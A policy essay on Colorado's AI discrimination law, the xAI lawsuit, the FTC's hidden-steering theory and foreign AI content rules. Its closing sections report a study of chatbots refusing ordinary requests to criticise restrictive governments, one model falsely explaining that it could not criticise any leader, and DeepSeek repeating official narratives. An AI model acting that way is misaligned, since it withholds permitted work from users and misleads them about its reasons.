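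The department first claims that the act compelled discrimination. It argues that almost any system will produce some difference between groups, and that a deployer that finds one must assess the risk and act before any court has decided whether the difference is unlawful. The easiest way to be safe is then to adjust the system until the groups' results are equal. "Demographic calibration becomes the standard for compliance," the department wrote, in a passage reproduced in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*. The warehouse company would be calibrating in this way if it added points to women's scores.

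The other claim is that the act's diversity exemption authorised discrimination. On this view, a state that forbids companies to disfavour people by race can't let them do so for a cause it supports. Cooper and colleagues report that the department reads the exemption as allowing intentional discrimination.

A court could accept one claim without the other. If only the exemption is unconstitutional, a judge could remove it and leave the rest of the act in place. But if liability for unintentional impact compels discrimination, the same reasoning could invalidate that liability under Title VII, which has applied it to employers for half a century. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against a city that had thrown out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because too few Black candidates had passed. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote in a concurrence that the Court would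 eventually have to decide whether disparate impact law is compatible with equal protection.

### The case for the law

Colorado has not had to answer either complaint, because the court suspended the deadlines in April. Its lawyers have good arguments available.

Defenders of the act can argue that it regulated decisions, not opinions. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), the Supreme Court observed that a ban on racial discrimination in hiring will require an employer to take down a sign reading "White Applicants Only". This limits the employer's speech, but the law still regulates hiring. Similarly, a developer might have to change a model's outputs because of how a lender uses them, regardless of what the outputs express.

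They can also point out that the word "unlawful" left employers the defence of business necessity, so the act did not require equal results. The Justice Department's best reply is that companies don't know in advance which differences a court will excuse, so they may correct all of them. This prediction about how companies behave would be stronger with examples.

A company can often reduce a racial difference in outcomes without scoring anyone by race. Suppose a lender builds 100 versions of its program and finds two that predict repayment equally well. One approves 60% of white applicants and 50% of Black applicants, and the other approves 59% and 56%. The lender can choose the second without losing accuracy or using race to score any applicant.

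Opponents can answer that the lender still chose the program because of race. The Supreme Court has not settled whether choosing it for that reason is discrimination. A school board in Virginia replaced the entrance exam at a selective high school with a system that reserved places for students from every middle school, and the share of Asian American students fell sharply. In 2023 a federal appeals court upheld the change, partly because the new rules did not consider any student's race. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, and two justices objected.

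The civil rights case for the law is that a program has no motives, so a rule against intentional discrimination may leave nobody to blame when the program fails. The developer of the health-care program that favoured white patients did not intend to disfavour Black ones, and the patients could not have discovered the problem, since each saw only their own treatment. Punishing only intent may also make it safer for a company never to check its results by race. Colorado's act gave companies a reason to check. It also put part of the duty on the developer, who knows far more about the system than the employer or landlord who buys it.

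xAI objects that the legislature made no findings that AI systems discriminate. The lack of findings is a real weakness in a law that burdens speech. But xAI's own complaint cites three lawsuits that allege such discrimination, against a hiring platform, an insurer and a company that screens tenants. In one, Black policyholders said that State Farm's software had subjected their claims to extra checks and delays. These are allegations and not proof, but they show that the legislature was not inventing a problem.

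Defenders of the exemption can say that an employer who advertises more widely takes no interview away from anyone who has already applied. Men at the warehouse would face more competition from women, but they have no right to a smaller pool of applicants. This defence works only for outreach. If a bank used the exemption to approve loan applicants of one race at lower scores, the Justice Department would have the better argument.

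### A chatbot's answer and a loan score

The lawsuit concerns Grok, which people ask about history and businesses can use to screen résumés or process mortgages. xAI's terms for ordinary users forbid using it for high-stakes automated decisions about people's credit, jobs or housing, but its terms for businesses don't expressly forbid this. The arguments in the lawsuit are not equally strong for both kinds of use.

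| Argument | A chatbot's answer about history | A score in a loan decision |
|---|---|---|
| The law compels speech | Strong, but the 2024 act did not normally cover such answers | Weak, because the score mainly serves a transaction |
| The law favours a viewpoint | Strong if the law favours one side's answers | Weak, because the score takes no side in a debate |
| The law requires unequal treatment | Weak, because the answer gives nobody a loan or a job | Strong if the lender changes scores by race |
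| Hidden steering deceives the customer | Strong if the developer secretly slants a factual answer | Weak, because the lender knows that discrimination law applies |

A loan score may still count as a kind of speech. In *Dun & Bradstreet v. Greenmoss Builders* (1985), the Supreme Court treated a credit report as speech on a private matter, which gets less protection than public debate. Since the 1970s, federal law has restricted what lenders may consider. Much of that law would be in doubt if every credit score had the same protection as a newspaper editorial.

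Many uses fall in between. A recruiter might ask Grok to summarise an applicant's writing or suggest interview questions. The summary is more expressive than a score, but it may determine who gets the job. The 2024 act could cover a system that produced "any content" about a person if somebody used that content as a basis for an important decision.

xAI's best reply to the whole distinction is that both uses depend on the same model. If it retrained Grok to make fairer loan decisions, Grok's answers about history might change too. That would give the speech claim real force. But retraining is not the only way to comply. xAI could give lenders a separate system prompt, test the model on loan applications, or decline to sell it for that purpose. A judge would need evidence on whether those measures work.

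### The federal theory of hidden steering

In December 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365 to try to stop state AI laws. He created a Justice Department task force to sue states, told the Commerce Department to list burdensome laws, and asked advisers to draft legislation that would override state rules. In the order, he singled out Colorado's act as one that might "force AI models to produce false results". A president can't repeal a state law by order, so each of these measures depends on a court, an agency's existing powers or Congress.

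Trump also gave the FTC 90 days to explain when state laws that alter a model's "truthful outputs" conflict with federal consumer law. The FTC (2026) published its proposal on July 1, more than three months late, after a 2–0 vote. It relies on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices, and has four steps.

1. **An implied promise.** AI companies advertise their products as tools that give the best answer the technology allows. Users believe them. According to Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*, the FTC cites one developer's finding that people accept answers without further checking over 90% of the time.
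2. **A broken promise.** A company may deceive users if it deliberately steers a model towards a goal they didn't ask for and wouldn't expect. The FTC's example is a developer that secretly alters factual answers to correct supposed "historical injustices". Ordinary mistakes don't count, because nobody chose them.
3. **A way to comply.** The company can avoid deception by telling users what the model is for. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that a line "buried in terms of service" may not be enough. The notice has to be prominent and persistent enough to change what people expect.
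4. **A conflict with state law.** Obeying a state is no excuse for deceiving customers. If a state law requires deception, the FTC argues, federal law overrides it. Lawyers call this implied preemption, because Congress did not write it into the statute.

The third step undermines the fourth. Federal law clearly overrides a state law when nobody can obey both, but a company that adjusts its model for Colorado and tells its customers has obeyed both. The FTC could use a looser test, under which federal law also overrides a state law that obstructs a federal law's purpose. Arnold & Porter suggests the FTC might argue that Colorado's law pushes developers to make changes that are difficult to disclose fully. To succeed, the FTC would have to persuade a court that Congress meant a general ban on deception to displace state discrimination law.

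The theory also fits loan decisions poorly. The developer's customer is the lender, who already has to obey fair lending laws and would expect the program to comply with them. A lender would have more reason to feel deceived if the developer had never tested for discrimination. The applicant may be harmed by the score but usually never saw the developer's advertising.

### Objections to the FTC's proposal

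The Electronic Frontier Foundation objects to giving the government this role at all. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, argue that the government may not make itself "the arbiter of truth". The foundation filed its comments with two other digital rights groups, Public Knowledge and Fight for the Future. In *AI Policy Statement, Matter No. P264200* (2026), the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law and eight other groups asked the FTC to withdraw the proposal. The American Civil Liberties Union filed its own comment, *AI Policy Statement; Matter No. P264200* (2026), the same day. Cato and R Street also opposed the proposal, although they dislike Colorado's law.

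Some objections concern the FTC's evidence. *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (Fentonmiller, 2026) complains that the agency has not identified "a single false advertisement or deceived consumer". *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026), by the law firm BCLP, likewise found that all but one of the agency's examples were hypothetical. An agency can reasonably warn companies before anyone is hurt. But the first step of the FTC's theory is a claim about what users believe, which a survey could test by showing people a chatbot's advertising and asking whether they would expect the chatbot to follow discrimination law. If most said yes, following that law would not break any promise.

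Free Press (2026), a media advocacy group, points out that the FTC must prove a misrepresentation that was likely to mislead reasonable customers and was material, meaning that it would matter to their choices. Sayyed (2026) accepts that AI companies have no exemption from Section 5 and cites earlier cases about specific claims, including one in which the FTC accused IntelliVision of advertising facial recognition software as free of racial and gender bias without adequate evidence. The agency treated undisclosed bias as the deception in that case, but now suggests that an undisclosed correction of bias could be deceptive.

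The think tank TechFreedom (2026) challenged the claim about state law in March, before the proposal came out. It argued that Section 5 "by its terms, preempts no state law", and that state rules on deceptive practices are valid unless they cannot coexist with it. A policy statement can't change this, since it only describes how an agency intends to use its existing powers.

Free speech is also a problem for the federal side. If xAI is right that every choice in designing a model is protected expression, the FTC will struggle to punish a company for designing one with progressive views. The agency can reply that it targets false advertising, which the First Amendment does not protect. That reply is strong when a company has broken a specific promise, but much weaker when the company has only used general slogans, which Cato says nobody can check. ZwillGen's objection that models have no natural,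 accurate state also makes the FTC's case harder.

### The replacement law

Colorado repealed the 2024 act on May 14, 2026, less than three weeks after the Justice Department joined the lawsuit. LawFuel's *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act* (2026) reports that companies must comply with the replacement, SB 26-189, from January 1, 2027. Besides the lawsuit, another reason for the change was a March proposal from a working group that Polis had convened. The group proposed removing the duty to guard against algorithmic discrimination and asking developers for fewer disclosures.

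The replacement law dropped developers' broad duty to prevent discriminatory results. It kept the focus on important decisions about people, and the attorney general still enforces it. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes the change as a shift from the technology to its real-world results. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC Takes Aim at AI Accuracy* (2026), the replacement explicitly provides that AI companies can still be liable for discriminatory outcomes from customers' use of their products.

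The FTC named the new law too because of that liability. Suppose a tenant-screening company sells its program to a landlord, who uses it to reject qualified Black tenants. If the developer may have to share the blame, it has a reason to change the program beforehand. But the law does not order it to change any output or to hide such a change. The developer could instead improve its data, warn landlords about unsuitable uses, or stop selling to those who ignore the warnings. The FTC's claim of a direct conflict is therefore weaker against the new law than against the old one.

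xAI's case also has to change. Its viewpoint claim relied on the contrast between the old duty and the diversity exemption, and a company doesn't need an exemption from a duty it no longer has. The court has allowed xAI to amend its complaint.

For now Weiser can't enforce either law. Under an order of April 27, xAI must ask for a preliminary injunction, a temporary block on the law, within 28 days after Colorado adopts final rules. Weiser can't act on any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the judge rules on that request. If the judge ruled on March 1, 2027, for example, companies would be safe from enforcement for anything they did up to March 15. Cooper and colleagues describe the agreement as protecting xAI, but the order's wording isn't limited to xAI.

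*Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that the attorney general scheduled a hearing on the proposed rules for October 26. Technology companies, banks and other businesses asked him to reconsider the rules, citing possible conflicts with existing laws and too little time to prepare, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. By mid-November, the court's record showed no request for an injunction and no ruling on any of xAI's claims. There has also been no sign of a final version of the FTC's proposal since comments closed on July 31.

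### Values, facts and legal authority

Several of the claims are factual, although the parties often present them as matters of principle. Evidence could show whether complying makes a particular system less accurate, whether Grok would need retraining, and whether users expect a chatbot to ignore discrimination law. It could also show how often companies respond to a disparity by changing scores based on race, a response the Justice Department treats as nearly inevitable. Neither side has yet had to prove any of these claims in court.

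Other claims are about who has the power to decide. Whether Section 5 overrides a state law depends on what Congress enacted, and whether Colorado can regulate a decision made in another state depends on how the Constitution divides power. Someone could admire Colorado's aims but conclude that the state exceeded its authority, or object to those aims but agree with TechFreedom that the FTC has no authority to override the law.

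The disagreement over equal protection is different, because people can agree on every fact about the lender with 100 programs and still disagree about its choice. Some think equality requires the lender to ignore race throughout. Others think it requires the lender to avoid needlessly adding to the disadvantages of a group that has already suffered many. A judge will have to choose between these views and express the choice as an interpretation of the Fourteenth Amendment. The speech claims also require a value judgment, because a court must decide how to trade off freedom of expression against fairer decisions.

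Colorado's law was value-laden, as xAI says, but so is the Fourteenth Amendment, on which xAI relies. The court may never decide whether the state was right about discrimination, because it could block the replacement law for regulating too much business outside Colorado.

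## How China, the European Union and the United Kingdom set such requirements

Colorado and the federal government disagree about values, but both publish their rules, and companies can challenge those rules in court. China, the European Union (EU) and the United Kingdom also have rules on bias or false information that apply to AI. They differ somewhat in the values they name, but more in who interprets those values and what people can do about a bad decision.

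| | China | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values the rules name | Core socialist values, non-discrimination, accuracy | Non-discrimination, free expression, fair elections | Equality, through ordinary discrimination law |
| Who interprets them | Government ministries | Companies first, then regulators and courts | Tribunals and courts |
| How anyone tests compliance | Question sets with pass rates | Companies' own assessments, with outside audits of the largest platforms | No standard test, only evidence in each case |
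| How people can challenge a decision | Mainly complaints to the company or a ministry | Complaints, then national or EU courts | Tribunals and courts |

### China's 2023 measures

Seven Chinese government bodies, led by the Cyberspace Administration, issued the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). The measures cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. A university that builds a model only for its own research is exempt. Article 4 includes these duties:

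- uphold the "Core Socialist Values" and avoid banned content, such as content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or spreads "fake and harmful information";
- take effective measures to prevent discrimination by race, ethnicity, faith, nationality, region, sex, age, profession or health;
- take effective measures to make generated content more accurate and reliable.

The second duty resembles Colorado's 2024 act, and the third resembles the American truth-seeking principle. The first duty sounds milder than it is. The twelve core socialist values that the Communist Party has promoted since 2012 include words few Americans would object to, such as democracy, freedom and equality, but the Party decides what those words mean in China.

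The duties can also conflict. A chatbot that accurately described how soldiers killed protesters in Beijing in 1989 would meet the accuracy requirement, but officials would probably say the description harmed the nation's image. The measures don't specify which duty takes priority. A company can guess, though, because officials are much more likely to punish it for including the description than for omitting it.

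In China, any service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security assessment and file details of its algorithms with the government. A company that discovers illegal output must stop it, correct the model, for example by retraining it, and report the matter. Officials can issue warnings, order corrections, suspend a service and have foreign services blocked.

### How China turns values into pass rates

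Companies can show that they comply by following a technical standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), which took effect on November 1, 2025. The standard is formally only recommended, but it supports the filing process, so a company that ignores it takes a risk. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and a research institute of the police ministry helped draft it.

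The standard lists 31 risks. Eight concern core socialist values, nine concern discrimination, and the rest include violations of privacy and copyright, and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine. A company then follows four main steps.

1. **Check the training text.** The company samples each source and can't use one if more than 5% of its content is illegal or "unhealthy".
2. **Write test questions.** It needs at least 2,000, with 50 or more on each of the 17 risks that concern socialist values or discrimination. It updates them at least once a month.
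3. **Test the answers.** Staff check the model's answers to at least 1,000 randomly chosen questions, and software does the same. At least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks.
4. **Test the refusals.** The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a sample it should.

These numbers are far more definite than anything in the American neutrality rules, but they guarantee less than they seem to. If 50 of a company's 2,000 questions concern sex discrimination, about 25 of them will appear in a sample of 1,000. The model could fail all of those and still pass, because it can fail up to 100 questions.

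This test sets no pass rate for accuracy, and assessors only check that the company has technical measures to improve it. The standard also describes accuracy partly as agreement with "mainstream perception", which is a poor guide to the truth in China, where the state controls the news.

The limit on refusals stops companies from making a chatbot that won't discuss China at all. The questions it should answer must cover China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects, and its answers must not harm the national image. A chatbot therefore does best when it gives answers officials would approve of, since refusing to answer can lower its score.

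The standard mixes aims that most governments share with aims specific to one-party rule. TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, a forerunner from the committee that prepared the standard, already combined the two. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), an American research group that translated these documents, says in *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data* that "safety" in a companion draft on training data includes both preventing disinformation and censoring criticism of Communist Party rule. CSET doubts that officials can enforce the stricter parts of the final standard, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and update their models often.

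China still had no single AI law in January 2026, and DLA Piper's *AI Laws of the World* (2026) listed the 2023 measures among the rules that applied. The government has since added rules for chatbots that imitate people, such as AI companions. Digital Policy Alert's *Content moderation regulation in Interim Measures* records that the new rules took effect on July 15, 2026, and include their own content bans. An earlier draft would also have required training data to be consistent with socialist core values, according to Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*.

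Users can complain to the company or a ministry when a service breaks the rules. The measures themselves give a company no way to appeal a penalty. It could try suing under China's general law on administrative cases, but the courts are under the Party's leadership and can't strike down a rule for violating freedom of speech.

### The EU's rules on biased data

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, puts its main fairness duties on "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, lending and education. Under Article 10, developers must examine their data for biases that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, or lead to discrimination that EU law already prohibits. They must also take suitable steps to detect, prevent and reduce those biases.

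The reference to existing law leaves room for a defence, as Colorado's word "unlawful" does. An employer in the EU can generally justify a criterion that disadvantages women if it is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. The developer of the warehouse program would have to ask whether career gaps put women at a disadvantage and record what it did about them, but it would not have to make the pass rates equal.

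The AI Act sets no pass rate for bias. Most developers of these systems will assess their own compliance, guided by technical standards that European standards bodies are writing. National authorities can investigate and impose fines, which companies can contest in court. Anyone can complain to those authorities, and people can ask for an explanation of certain decisions that seriously affect them.

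A bank can't easily check whether its program treats ethnic groups differently if it doesn't know its customers' ethnicity, and EU privacy law restricts the use of such data. In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act to give companies a legal basis for using sensitive data to detect bias (Article 4a), according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The original act already allowed this for high-risk systems under strict conditions. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes the change as extending the legal basis for certain kinds of bias detection.

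A bank that records people's ethnicity can find discrimination that it would otherwise miss, but someone could steal or misuse the records. Deciding whether to allow this means weighing fairness against privacy. The US Justice Department worries that Colorado's law makes companies think about race too much, whereas European legislators decided that a company sometimes has to look at race to find out whether it is treating people fairly.

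The same amendments delayed the high-risk rules, which were due to apply from August 2, 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they will now apply from December 2, 2027, to systems used in fields such as employment and education, and from August 2, 2028, to AI built into regulated products. No employer has yet had to comply with Article 10, so nobody knows how strictly authorities will interpret it.

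### The Digital Services Act and the charge of censorship

The EU's rules on false information are mostly in a different law, the Digital Services Act of 2022. At least once a year, online platforms and search engines with 45 million or more monthly users in the EU must assess the risks they create, including negative effects on "civic discourse and electoral processes". They must then take reasonable measures against those risks, pay for independent audits and publish reports. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide turnover.

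The act doesn't define misinformation or order companies to remove lawful falsehoods. It lists freedom of expression among the rights that companies must consider, so removing too many posts also counts as a risk. The act applies to chatbots built into sufficiently large platforms, such as Grok on X.

Romania shows why the duty is contentious. In December 2024 its constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election after intelligence agencies reported a coordinated campaign on TikTok for the winner, Călin Georgescu. The Commission then opened an investigation into whether TikTok had properly managed the risks to the election. Supporters of the act saw the investigation as protecting voters from manipulation. Two months after the annulment, in Munich, US Vice President JD Vance cited it as evidence that European governments were afraid of their own voters.

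In July 2025 the Republican majority on the House Judiciary Committee called the act a foreign censorship threat. It argued that platforms usually have one set of rules for the whole world, so European pressure changes what Americans can post. It cited a Commission workshop where, by the committee's account, an exercise classed the phrase "we need to take back our country" as illegal hate speech. The following month Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, warned more than a dozen technology companies that censoring American users to satisfy European or British law might amount to deceiving them. The FTC later used much the same theory against Colorado.

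The Commission rejects the charge. It says that the act applies only in the EU, that other laws decide which content is illegal, and that platforms make more than 99% of their moderation decisions on their own initiative, under their own terms. The last point is weakened by the possibility that a platform that fears a fine may write stricter terms. The Commission issued the first fine under the act in December 2025, when it fined X €120 million for misleading blue check marks, a poor database of advertisements and obstacles to researchers seeking data. None of these violations concerned removing posts, but American officials also called the fine an attack on free speech.

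The American objection is strongest on vagueness. Nobody can say exactly how much harm to "civic discourse" is too much, so a cautious company may remove lawful posts. However, users can appeal when a platform removes their posts, and X can ask the EU's courts to overturn a fine from the Commission, while China's regulators face no comparable check from judges.

### The United Kingdom's change of focus

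The British government founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to test advanced models. It said the institute would explore risks ranging from "bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI. On February 14, 2025, Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

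Kyle made the change on the day of Vance's speech in Munich, three days after Britain and the United States declined to sign an international statement on AI at a summit in Paris. The timing suggests that Britain may have wanted to please Washington, but doesn't prove it. The institute had already spent much of its effort on security, and a small team of specialists may achieve more with a narrower task. The United States also dropped the word "safety" when it renamed its own institute in June 2025.

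Dropping bias from the list is also a value judgment, since it means deciding that an attack on a power station matters more than unfair rejections from thousands of jobs. But it changed no one's legal duties, because the institute is not a regulator and tests models mostly by agreement with the companies that make them.

British discrimination law applies to AI. Under the Equality Act 2010, a rejected applicant can take an employer to a tribunal over a criterion that puts women at a disadvantage, and the employer can defend it as a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Public bodies must also consider equality. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police partly because the force had never properly checked whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. Ed Bridges, who brought the case, didn't have to prove that the software was biased.

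British rules on falsehood are narrow. The Online Safety Act 2023 makes it a crime to knowingly send a false message, intending to cause non-trivial psychological or physical harm, without a reasonable excuse. A chatbot's accidental error about polling hours would not qualify. Ministers had planned to make platforms deal with content that was lawful but harmful to adults, but dropped the plan after critics said it threatened free speech.

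The institute still does some research on misinformation. In December 2025 its researchers and their colleagues published experiments in *Science* in which almost 77,000 people discussed politics with chatbots. The methods that made the chatbots more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. The government can study this as a security problem without deciding which political opinions are true.

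### DeepSeek and official Chinese narratives

The renamed American institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models on September 30, 2025. It found that they repeated four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American reference models. The center ran copies of the models on its own computers, so a filter on DeepSeek's website can't explain the result.

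The center is part of a government that competes with China, and its staff decided which narratives were misleading. But one would expect this result from a company that has to follow the Chinese standard, and other researchers have found similar behaviour. DeepSeek publishes its models for anyone to modify, and in early 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained one of them, R1, to answer questions that the original avoided.

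American models can pick up official narratives too, even though no Chinese rule governs how their developers train them. In May 2026 scholars at American universities published a study in *Nature* on models trained on text that governments had influenced. According to the Associated Press' *AI chatbots are at risk of spreading government restrictions on online speech* (2026), the scholars asked ChatGPT whether China is a democracy. It answered in English that China is not generally considered one, and in Chinese that "it depends on how you define 'democracy.'" The scholars found no evidence that governments had deliberately tried to influence chatbots, but they expect governments to do so.

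### Chatbots that decline to criticise restrictive governments

In July 2026, the Oversight Board published a larger test, run in March, that looked for traces of censorship laws in models from both countries. The Board is an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions. A trust that Meta set up funds the Board, but Meta had no part in the research.

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) covers five places that actively punish criticism of the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). In each place, the researchers picked four targets, such as a named leader or the government as a whole. They sent seven requests about each target to ten models, five times each, for 14,000 requests in total. Technical failures left 13,524 usable answers. All the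 requests were in English and came from Australia.

Two of the seven requests asked for criticism, in the form of a protest flyer or a satirical limerick. On average, the models refused 14% of these requests about the permissive places and 34% of those about the restrictive ones. The models differed greatly.

| Model | Refused to criticise, permissive places | Refused to criticise, restrictive places |
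|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles, but none against Xi Jinping, the king of Thailand or the Saudi crown prince. It sometimes gave the false explanation that it couldn't criticise any political leader. Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's law against insulting the monarchy, although the request came from a country where that law doesn't apply. The Oversight Board warns that a model's explanation is not reliable evidence of why it refused.

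The gap did not appear in every kind of request. When the researchers asked for a yes-or-no opinion of a leader or government, the models refused 41% of the time for both groups of places. When the models did answer, they were more likely to say there were no good reasons to protest against a restrictive government than against a permissive one. They mentioned "risk" in 57% of those cases, compared with 12% for permissive governments, so many of these answers seem to have been based on the danger to the user. DeepSeek-V3's answers differed in that all 60 of its opinions about China's leaders and institutions were favourable.

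The Oversight Board could not determine the cause. It suggests that models may absorb bias from their training text, that post-training may make them too cautious, and that companies may be avoiding legal trouble or responding to government pressure. Nicolas Suzor, a Board member who helped lead the research, goes further in *An Export We Don't Want* and sees a "clear implication" that the models somehow reflect repressive countries' restrictions.

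Concern for the user could explain part of the gap. The request for a flyer said there was a protest in, for example, Thailand, and didn't mention that the user was in Australia. Someone who hands out such a flyer in Bangkok could go to prison, so a careful person might also hesitate to write it. Most models did refuse flyers more often than limericks. But safety doesn't explain the refusals about Taiwan, where people can protest freely. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of the requests to criticise Taiwan's authorities, compared with 7.5% of those about the other four permissive places. It may have learned to treat anything about Taiwan as sensitive.

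The study tested models directly rather than the chatbots most people use, and companies have since released newer versions. But it provides data on a question that American officials have mostly discussed with hypothetical examples. *Chilling Political Dissent* (Calvert, 2026) contrasts the Board's findings with the FTC's "speculative" premise that companies secretly distort answers for ideological reasons.

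### What separates these systems

Every law is value-laden, so the label doesn't distinguish the Chinese, EU and UK regulatory systems. Even the EU's ban on AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent is value-laden. According to AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, that ban took effect on December 2, 2026.

The systems differ less in openness than one might expect. China publishes the pass rates a model must meet, while the White House budget office has never said how neutral a model must be, so a developer in Shanghai may have a clearer target than one in San Francisco. But outsiders can't see which questions a Chinese company used to test its model, or what officials told it in private.

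An important difference between the United States and China is whether a court can strike down a rule for being one-sided. A federal judge struck down California's election deepfake law partly for that reason. China's ban on harming the nation's image is also one-sided, since it doesn't limit praise of the government, but no Chinese court can strike it down on that ground.

A right of appeal doesn't by itself make a law acceptable. Thailand publishes its law against insulting the monarchy, and people can appeal against their convictions, but they still face up to 15 years in prison for each offence. That law is worse than an ordinary discrimination law because it punishes criticism of the people in power, and a rule's mistakes are much harder to find and correct when people can't criticise it. A British employer who loses a discrimination case can campaign to repeal the Equality Act, but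 a Chinese company whose chatbot argued against core socialist values would be breaking the rule it was criticising.

By this standard, some pressure in democracies is also a problem, because a company that quietly changes its model to please an official leaves nothing for a court to review. The Oversight Board wants AI companies to publish the government requests they receive and to tell users when a legal restriction has affected an answer. The US budget office already lets agencies ask vendors about changes made for other governments. Neither kind of disclosure would reveal a restriction that a model picked up from its training text without its developer noticing. To reveal those restrictions, developers would have to run tests like the Board's on their own models and publish the results.
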